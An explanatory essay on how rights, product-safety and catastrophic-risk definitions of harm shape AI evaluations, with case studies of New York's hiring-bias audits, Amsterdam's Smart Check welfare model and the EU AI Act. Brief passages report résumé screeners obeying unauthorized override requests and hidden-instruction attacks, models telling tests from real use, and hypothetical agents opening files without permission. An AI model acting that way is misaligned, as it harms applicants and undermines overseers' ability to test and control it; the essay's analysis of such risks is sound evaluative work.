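# How rights-based and safety-based definitions of harm decide what AI evaluations measure

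## Three definitions of harm and how each becomes a test

An AI evaluation systematically tests an AI model, or a product that contains one, to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and how it affects people. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) adds that the purpose of measuring how AI systems behave and affect society is "to inform decisions about their use". Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, academics run them on models from many developers, and some laws require them. Whoever runs an evaluation must first decide what would count as a bad result, and that requires a definition of harm.

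Evaluators looking for different harms can reach different verdicts on the same model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the American company Anthropic, screen 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in their names. The model put forward candidates with distinctively Black names 0.70 percentage points more often than candidates with distinctively White ones. The gap is small, but with so many pairs it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and Gao, Jiang and Yan hold that a screener favouring either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gave the same model and 16 others medical cases in which only the patient's race and sex changed. None of its 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after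 correction for the number of comparisons.

The medical data also point to another kind of harm, that patients may get the wrong dose. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Software and prompt format also varied, so the models may not account for all of that spread, but it is hard to see how both extremes could be good medicine. These models would pass a check for discrimination but raise many questions in a check of whether patients get the right dose.

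### Model, system and use

Evaluations disagree partly because they test different things under one name. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses "model" for the component independent of any deployment and "system" for a model inside an application. A system includes the model's instructions, the documents it can read, the filters around it and its users' permissions. A third thing to test is the system's use in a particular place, with real applicants or patients and with staff who may or may not follow its advice.

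The same model can behave very differently depending on the system built around it. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built résumé screeners on four models and had unauthorized users ask them to override a decision. The screeners complied with about 65% of these requests. Stating the permission rules clearly and separating the résumé text from the instructions could cut that to 1%. Similar measures cut the success rate of attacks using instructions hidden in the résumé from about 96% to below 6%. None of these changes involved retraining, so a single verdict on "the model" would have been wrong for one configuration or the other.

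Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, consultants working for a nonprofit put voters' questions to seven chatbots. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting logistics one time in three. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website. In effect, they were arguing over whether the consultants had tested the model or the system.

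Use is the hardest of the three to study. Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators can measure biased associations in a model's outputs without considering a particular application, but connecting those associations with actual discrimination requires studying the people and institutions downstream.

### Where the three definitions come from

In a rights-based framing, harm is an unjustified interference with a person's legal rights, such as equal treatment, privacy or dignity. The idea comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. In 2011 the United Nations adopted Guiding Principles under which businesses also have a responsibility to respect those rights. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, turned the principles into a procedure for testing models. They weigh a harm by its severity, how many people it affects and which people,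 whether it can be remedied, and how likely it is.

The best-known measuring technique came from economists who study discrimination. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues kept that basic design but replaced the employer with a language model.

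In the product-safety framing, harm is injury or damage that a product causes in its intended or foreseeable use. Product regulators use this definition and prefer to write limits that a laboratory can check. Ződi's *The EU AI Act* gives the example of European toy rules, which prohibit certain substances and set requirements for physical and chemical properties. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers combine how bad a failure would be with how likely it is, then set a target probability of dangerous failure that society can accept. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has much the same formula for risk.

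The catastrophic-risk framing counts only very large harms. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framing grew out of national security worries about biological weapons and cyberattacks, and out of research on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Governments took up these concerns together at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and their declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy.

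The second edition of the scientific report that followed from the summit, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which the first edition had covered. The report did this to concentrate on a field with high uncertainty and to complement other bodies, including a United Nations panel, not because anyone had found that bias had gone away. It kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy, so its scope is still wider than catastrophe in the strict sense.

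### Five choices between a definition and a test

To turn a definition of harm into a test, someone has to decide whom or what to protect, what to test, how much harm counts, what evidence to accept and when to run the test. These five choices make it possible to compare rules as different as a city's hiring law and a company's policy on bioweapons.

Election tests measure different things depending on whom or what the testers want to protect. In the American test, the consultants looked for factual errors. They found that 13.9% of the October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that in 5.9% the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A year earlier, the Dutch data protection authority, a rights body, had looked for slanted advice. Its *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides.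 The chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. A chatbot could give slanted advice like this even if it got every polling date right.

The definition of harm tends to determine what is tested, though not automatically. A specialist worried about weapons has good reason to test the model itself, because any product that contains it could expose its dangerous knowledge. Rights assessors need to consider the setting in which the model is used. Raman and colleagues tried their procedure on political journalism, with five models writing about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets. They did not measure one of their own criteria, whether anyone can put the harm right, because it depends on the newsroom and its editors. Product regulators usually test products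 with a declared purpose. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, note that general-purpose AI is a poor fit for this approach because it has no single purpose to declare.

The three framings differ most on how much harm counts. Kaminski and Selbst write that European rights law typically depends on whether someone has violated a right, and doesn't require measuring how much harm resulted. Product law relies on tools such as recalls, which make sense only if harm is acceptable up to a point. A product engineer would therefore naturally measure the rate of harm, which depends on how people use the product.

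Yu and colleagues give a worked case with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) it refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content, which sounds like nearly the same performance. They then multiplied the share it did not refuse by how often such requests turn up in real conversations:

exposure rate = (1 − refusal rate) × how common the request is

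This gives roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 queries, about a sixfold difference. This calculation still leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many hateful answers.

Under the catastrophic-risk framing, the two rates matter only if they add up to a disaster, and averages are of little use. Burden and colleagues describe a tradition of testing, which they call "evals", in which evaluators try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Benchmark builders more often report an average over many tasks.

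Evidence of harm is easiest to gather in product testing, where testers can count failures. Rights violations are harder to establish. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that rights are often undetermined and open to different interpretations, so a statistical gap usually leads to an argument about whether it is justified, and rarely settles that argument. For catastrophes, there are almost no cases to count, so testers rely on indirect signs of ability. Sometimes a failure to prove safety is enough to prompt action, although product regulators would not normally treat it as a test result. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

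A popular test doesn't necessarily reflect anyone's considered view of what matters most, because convenience as well as principle affects which tests people run. Anyone with access to a model can easily swap the names on a résumé and record a yes or a no thousands of times, whereas following real applicants through a company's hiring process takes months and requires the company's permission.

The remaining difference is timing. Ződi observes that product rules work in advance, while courts fill in the content of rights afterwards, through arguments about particular people: "Thinking in human rights is always thinking in cases." Tests for catastrophic harm have to come before the harm occurs, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

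Bias audits have the same problem. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models on job, loan and emergency-room cases that differed only in the person's name. The models were later asked, in an open question, what the plainest of these comparisons had been for, and 89% of their answers named a fairness or bias test.

### One loan assistant, three reports

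Suppose a bank puts a loan assistant on its website to answer customers' questions and recommend whether to approve applications. The assistant runs on a frontier model that the bank rents from an AI company. All figures about the bank and the assistant are invented.

| | Rights test | Product test | Catastrophic-risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what to protect | Applicants' right to equal treatment | Customers' money | The public at large |
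| What to test | The assistant in use, with the bank's real applicants | The assistant as the bank has configured it | The underlying model |
| How much harm counts | Any gap the bank cannot justify | More than 5 seriously wrong answers per 100,000 conversations | Real help towards a mass-casualty weapon |
| Evidence | Approval rates by group, then the bank's reasons | Errors counted in a million test conversations | Specialists' attempts to get such help |
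| When | After three months of use | Before launch | Before the AI company releases the model |
| Result | 60% approved in one group, 42% in the other | 3 per 100,000 | No useful help |
| Decision | The bank suspends the recommendations | The bank launches the assistant | The AI company releases the model |

All three reports can be accurate. The product testers count something like a misquoted interest rate as an error, but not a refusal that follows the bank's lending rules, so their test misses the 18-point gap. Their own figure is also more worrying than it looks, because at two million conversations a year, 3 per 100,000 means about 60 badly misinformed customers. The rights assessors would not notice these errors if they fell evenly on both groups. The weapons specialists did not examine the bank.

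The product test also needs a large enough sample to show that the error rate is under the limit of 5 per 100,000. The testers found 30 errors in a million conversations, so they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 4.1 per 100,000. If they had stopped at 100,000 conversations and found 3 errors, the observed rate would have been the same, but the true rate could have been nearly 8 per 100,000.

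The approval gap is large and real, but it doesn't yet show discrimination, since the two groups may differ in income or debt. An obvious next step would be to submit the same applications under different names. That test might well find nothing, since in the lending part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran detected no difference between groups that survived correction. They also warn that "an audit certifies the interface and wording it tests", so finding no difference could mislead the bank. The assistant could ignore names completely and still mark down applicants with short credit histories, which might be more common in one group. The gap would then remain, and lawyers would have to argue about whether the bank's reason for it is good enough.

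None of the three tests would show whether the assistant, once it has access to the bank's records, opens files it has no permission to open. A privacy lawyer would call that a violation, an engineer would call it a defect, and a researcher on catastrophic risk might see an early sign of loss of control, but one of them would first have to think of testing for it.

### Mixed frameworks, and two meanings of "safety"

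Few laws or policies fit entirely into one column of that table. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights, and think the combination can fail if it ignores how differently the two traditions are built. The Act's drafters wanted to protect fundamental rights, but developers of high-risk systems must reduce risks only until they judge the "residual risk" tolerable. A post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

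Mei and Sag (2025) go further in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*. They argue that the purpose of the rights language in EU rules is to provide rhetorical cover for managing systemic risks and keeping institutions stable. Kaminski and Selbst offer a more charitable explanation, which is that the Act can resemble product law because other European laws, such as those on data protection, already give individuals rights and ways to enforce them. Which reading is right makes little difference to the engineer designing the test, because both require estimating a level of risk and judging whether it is acceptable.

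The word "safety" is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks under a definition that includes any effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI, which covers both biased outputs and help with weapons. Even in narrower use, the word covers two of the three framings, a product that doesn't injure its user and a model that doesn't contribute to a catastrophe. A company that announces its model has passed safety tests could mean either one. Burden and colleagues found the same problem with "capability evaluation". Regulators and developers use the term when they want to know whether a system is too dangerous to deploy, while businesses use it when they want to know whether the system can do a job, so a high score can be a reason to block a system or a reason to buy it.

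## Tests for discrimination: New York's hiring audits and Amsterdam's welfare model

Equal treatment is probably the easiest right to measure, because testers can compare how often a system favours one group over another. New York City requires private employers to make this comparison for their automated hiring tools. Amsterdam made it for Smart Check, a model the city built to decide which welfare applications to investigate, and cancelled the project after seeing the results.

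### New York's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and warn candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The law took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it made New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

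The heart of the audit is a single calculation:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

The city's rules give the example of a tool that screens résumés. The tool advances 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is their rate divided by the White applicants' rate, or 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for combinations such as Asian women.

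Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it leaves open whether 0.84 is good enough. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of a harmful disparity and a reason to look further. Under Local Law 144, however, an employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Illinois went further in January 2026 and prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

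The ratio is also unstable for small groups. The lowest ratio in the city's example is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool advanced 7 of the 17, and advancing one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but still require the group's size and selection rate. This exemption is statistically sensible, but it means that audits provide the least information about the smallest minorities. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, employers had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

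Many tools score each applicant and leave the employer to set the cutoff. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi et al., 2023) argues that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how the scores are spread. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and an employer who interviews only those 20 would then interview no women.

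The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't require auditors to check how a tool treats older, disabled or pregnant applicants, who have long faced discrimination at work. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites earlier research that attributes the omission partly to industry lobbying. Convenience may also have played a part, since the law takes its categories from a form on which employers already report the demographics of their staff to the federal government. Wright and colleagues note that the first American case of algorithmic hiring bias, settled in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit of that system could have found no bias.

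Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law also doesn't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, including the people who act on the tool's output. A fair tool could be part of an unfair hiring process, or recruiters could correct for a biased tool.

### Who posted an audit

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. The researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards companies that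 hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ for shops or warehouses.

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer who gives equal weight to the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion is not covered, but would be if the score counted for 51%. Two companies using the same tool on the same applicants could therefore have different obligations, and outsiders can't see the weights each company uses.

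Employers used this freedom. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted nothing and an outsider can't tell whether it has no tool, has an exempt one or is violating the law.

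Employers also have a good reason not to publish an unflattering audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios probably make the tools look better than they are as a group, because only nine of the 386 that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8, whereas auditors in the companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that line.

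Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024, which took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. They found 116, posted by 31 organisations, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with nine in 386 because the two count different things. An audit contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%.

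Some of these audits provide little evidence about whether a hiring tool discriminates. The rules allow invented test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit did not test how the tool scores people.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. The city's own example has 250 such people. If all 250 were Black, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51 if the tool rejected them all, or rise to 1.27 if it advanced them all. Gerchick and colleagues ran this worst-case calculation on the published audits and found that 70% of the true ratios could be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, because it assumes that all the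 missing people belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still enough to make a "pass" doubtful.

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing these requirements. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's staff telephoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies whose audits the department had reviewed, where the department had found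 one problem.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

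The department's claim about widespread non-compliance carries little weight, because it had investigated very little. All 32 companies had published audits, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing. In testimony to the city council, the department cited the small number of complaints and described an "education-first approach". But the small number isn't reassuring, because a rejected applicant usually has no way of knowing that a tool was involved, let alone that it treated other people better.

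### Smart Check

Amsterdam had much stronger reasons to look for bias. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and an algorithm had helped to pick them out. The affair brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam had begun designing Smart Check in 2019, and its officials wanted to show that a city could use such an algorithm fairly.

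Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. Amsterdam gave them the model and its code, and ran their tests on personal data that it could not legally share. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains MIT Technology Review's account of the people involved.

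Smart Check was meant to replace a caseworker's first look at a welfare application. If an application seems suspicious, an investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that a model would flag fewer people and be right more often.

The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but did not use gender, nationality or age. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator. The team chose an interpretable type of model so that staff could see which facts had raised the score.

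The developers then had to decide what "fair" meant. They chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that the harm lay in being investigated for nothing and that all groups should bear this burden equally. Other definitions were available, and Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
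| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

In 2022 the team tried the model on about a year's worth of recent applications. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's definition, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. Unusually, the team also ran the same test on the city's caseworkers, who had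 the opposite bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western background and deserving investigation. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

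The city then ran a live pilot in 2023 with nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking out the applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned, but in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played some part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a gap of 22% between women and men would fall just short of the usual standard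 for statistical significance, but it would meet that standard if the model wrongly flagged 25%.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine the model. He admitted, though, that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised it. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

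Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". His complaint is fair, since Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

### Why the fairness measures conflict

Smart Check could not have satisfied all four measures in the table because the base rate, the share of applications that deserve investigation, differed between the two groups. Calculated from the table, it was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in the city's data.

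The conflict is easier to see in a smaller example with two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 20 applications contain serious errors, and in group B, 40 do. The middle column below shows a model that is equally accurate for both groups, in the sense that in each it catches 75% of the errors and a quarter of its flags are wrong. The right-hand column shows what might happen if the city used a stricter threshold for group B to equalise the burden of wrongful investigations.

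| | Group A | Group B, same accuracy | Group B, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Applicants flagged | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Share flagged among error-free applicants | 6% | 17% | 8% |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 75% | 50% |

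When the model is equally accurate for both groups, members of group B are twice as likely to face a pointless investigation. The stricter threshold makes the burden equal by Amsterdam's definition, but the model then misses half of group B's errors and only a quarter of group A's. An error-free applicant is also still more likely to be flagged in group B. This gap is unavoidable once the city has equalised its chosen measure, because 5 error-free applicants are flagged in each group, out of 60 in group B and 80 in group A.

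The general relationship, where *p* is the base rate, is:

share of error-free applicants flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × share of errors caught

If the base rate *p* differs between two groups and the two other terms on the right are equal, the left side must also differ, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone or never catches anything. A model that starts out unequal on every measure can narrow every gap, but it can't bring them all to zero. Lighthouse Reports compares the problem to whack-a-mole and slightly overstates it by writing that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

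Amsterdam's base rates, however, came from the judgements of past investigators, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. If investigators had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the data would show a higher base rate for migrants, and a model that copied those judgements would look accurate. The three measures that count wrong flags could not detect this, because a flag counts as wrong only when it disagrees with the investigators' verdict. The share of all applicants flagged doesn't depend on that verdict, but a gap between groups could come from either biased investigators or real differences.

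### The welfare recipients' objection

Most of the people whom Smart Check was supposed to treat fairly didn't want it. From the autumn of 2021, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024) credits the council with "valuable input" on the design. But in March 2022 the council told the city to stop, arguing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so subjecting every applicant to the algorithm was disproportionate.

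At a fraud rate of 3%, 48 of 1,600 applications would be fraudulent. A model that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged only 10% of the rest would catch 38 fraudulent applicants and send 155 honest ones to an investigator. The city was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so it would count fewer of those flags as wrong.

The city replied in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that a more accurate model would mean fewer unnecessary investigations and so be more proportionate than the existing system. An employee would check every flag, and another would make the final decision on benefits. The city also said it wanted to protect applicants, who can fall into debt if they are overpaid and have to return the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts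 as the project's aim. De Koning was more dismissive and thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree.

De Koning may well have been right that no version of Smart Check would have won the council over, but that doesn't make the council's objection irrational. The council was arguing about whether the city should score welfare applicants at all, and a better bias test could not answer that. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, similarly doubted that it was legitimate to judge people's future behaviour from data about the past, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

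The disagreement arises because measuring a disparity is different from judging whether an interference with someone's rights is justified. A model that wrongly flagged the same share of every group would pass Amsterdam's fairness test, whether that share was 15% or 50%. To judge whether the investigations are justified, a court would normally ask whether they serve a legitimate purpose and achieve it, whether a milder method would do, and whether the benefit is worth the burden on the people investigated. Conversely, an employer may be able to justify an impact ratio of 0.7 if the tool tests for something the job requires.

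Some of these questions have measurable answers. The city's best argument for Smart Check was that it would spare people needless investigations, but the pilot produced more investigations with hardly any gain in accuracy. After that, the interference would have been hard to defend even with identical error rates for every group. The council had reached the same conclusion 20 months before the city did, without any test results. Its reasons were partly about principle, though, and a successful pilot would not have settled those. Amsterdam had also carried out a human rights assessment of the algorithm, similar in spirit to the fundamental rights impact assessment that the EU AI Act requires of some deployers, and had gone ahead anyway.

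There is some evidence that the council's view is common among people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of how benefit recipients see AI in welfare decisions. A right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in designing these systems. Amsterdam did that, and the result suggests that consultation has limited use if the people consulted can change the model's variables but can't stop the project.

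The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The official decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), cites an evaluation that found the participation system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Until it had a replacement, the city planned to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients.

### What these tests leave out

A test for unequal treatment can find disparities only between groups that testers think to compare. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, a disparity the city had not checked for, and that the reweighting meant to help migrants had widened this gap. De Zwart had warned the city that equal results for migrants overall could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Testers can't compare every combination, because the groups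 soon become too small to measure, as with the 17 Native American women in New York's example.

Other harms don't show up in approval rates. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential decisions such as hiring, and that established methods look for numerical disparities. Stereotyping in an everyday conversation with a chatbot can demean people even when nobody loses a job or a benefit. A welfare investigation may be humiliating even if everyone is equally likely to be investigated.

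Neither test would reveal a model that acts outside its assigned task. This hardly mattered with Smart Check, which could only turn 15 facts into a score. But an employer today might use an AI agent that can open files, send messages and search company records. Like the bank's loan assistant in the earlier example, the agent might open files without permission, such as the medical records of employees it is ranking for promotion. Its impact ratios could all still be 1.0 if it ranked men and women of every background equally well. New York's rules define a hiring tool by its "simplified output", meaning a score, label, recommendation or ranking, so an auditor who follows them has no reason to examine what else the agent did. For the same reason, the résumé screeners that followed instructions from unauthorized users in the experiment by Roy, Majumdar and Deb could pass, as long as the people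 who benefited came evenly from all groups.

The auditor would miss this privacy violation because New York chose to measure only one right, equal treatment, using hiring records that employers already had.

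## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act has a much wider aim than New York's law, which protects one right in one setting. It seeks to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and a fair trial. Its method comes mostly from EU product law, which requires manufacturers to show that products such as toys and medical devices are safe before selling them.

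The Act's requirements depend mainly on a system's intended use. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as recognising employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that performs a safety function in certain products that EU law already regulates, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment, public benefits, policing and asylum. Most other systems face few or no requirements, although providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

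Amsterdam's Smart Check would almost certainly have been high-risk, because it helped officials decide which benefit applications to investigate. The city had built the model, so it would have been both the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act requires a different assessment for each role.

### Article 9 and the provider

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks over the system's whole life. The provider must:

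- identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
- estimate these risks, and those from any misuse that it could reasonably foresee;
- look for further risks in data from real use after launch;
- take measures to reduce the risks, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.

The provider must judge the risk that remains after these steps, called "residual risk", to be acceptable, but Article 9 doesn't define how much is acceptable. Unlike a toy manufacturer checking the legal limit for a toxic metal, a company that sells hiring software can't look up how many suitable applicants it may wrongly reject.

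In EU product law, technical standards often supply such details. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised standards" for the AI Act, and the European Commission then checks each one against the law. If a standard accurately reflects the legal requirements, the Commission submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. Authorities then presume that a provider following the standard has met the corresponding requirements, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

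The standard for Article 9 exists only as a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The committee based it on "product-safety-focused risk management" and took some definitions from standards for medical devices. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its advice on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights is in a non-binding annex.

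The committee's restraint is understandable, since nobody elected its members to decide how many people may wrongly lose a benefit. But it leaves the decision to the company that wants to sell the system, which has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which sometimes involves an outside body. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the check itself, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) notes in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A hiring tool could therefore get less independent scrutiny under the AI Act than under New York's Local Law 144, which requires an outside auditor, though the European check covers many more kinds of harm.

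### Article 27 and the deployer

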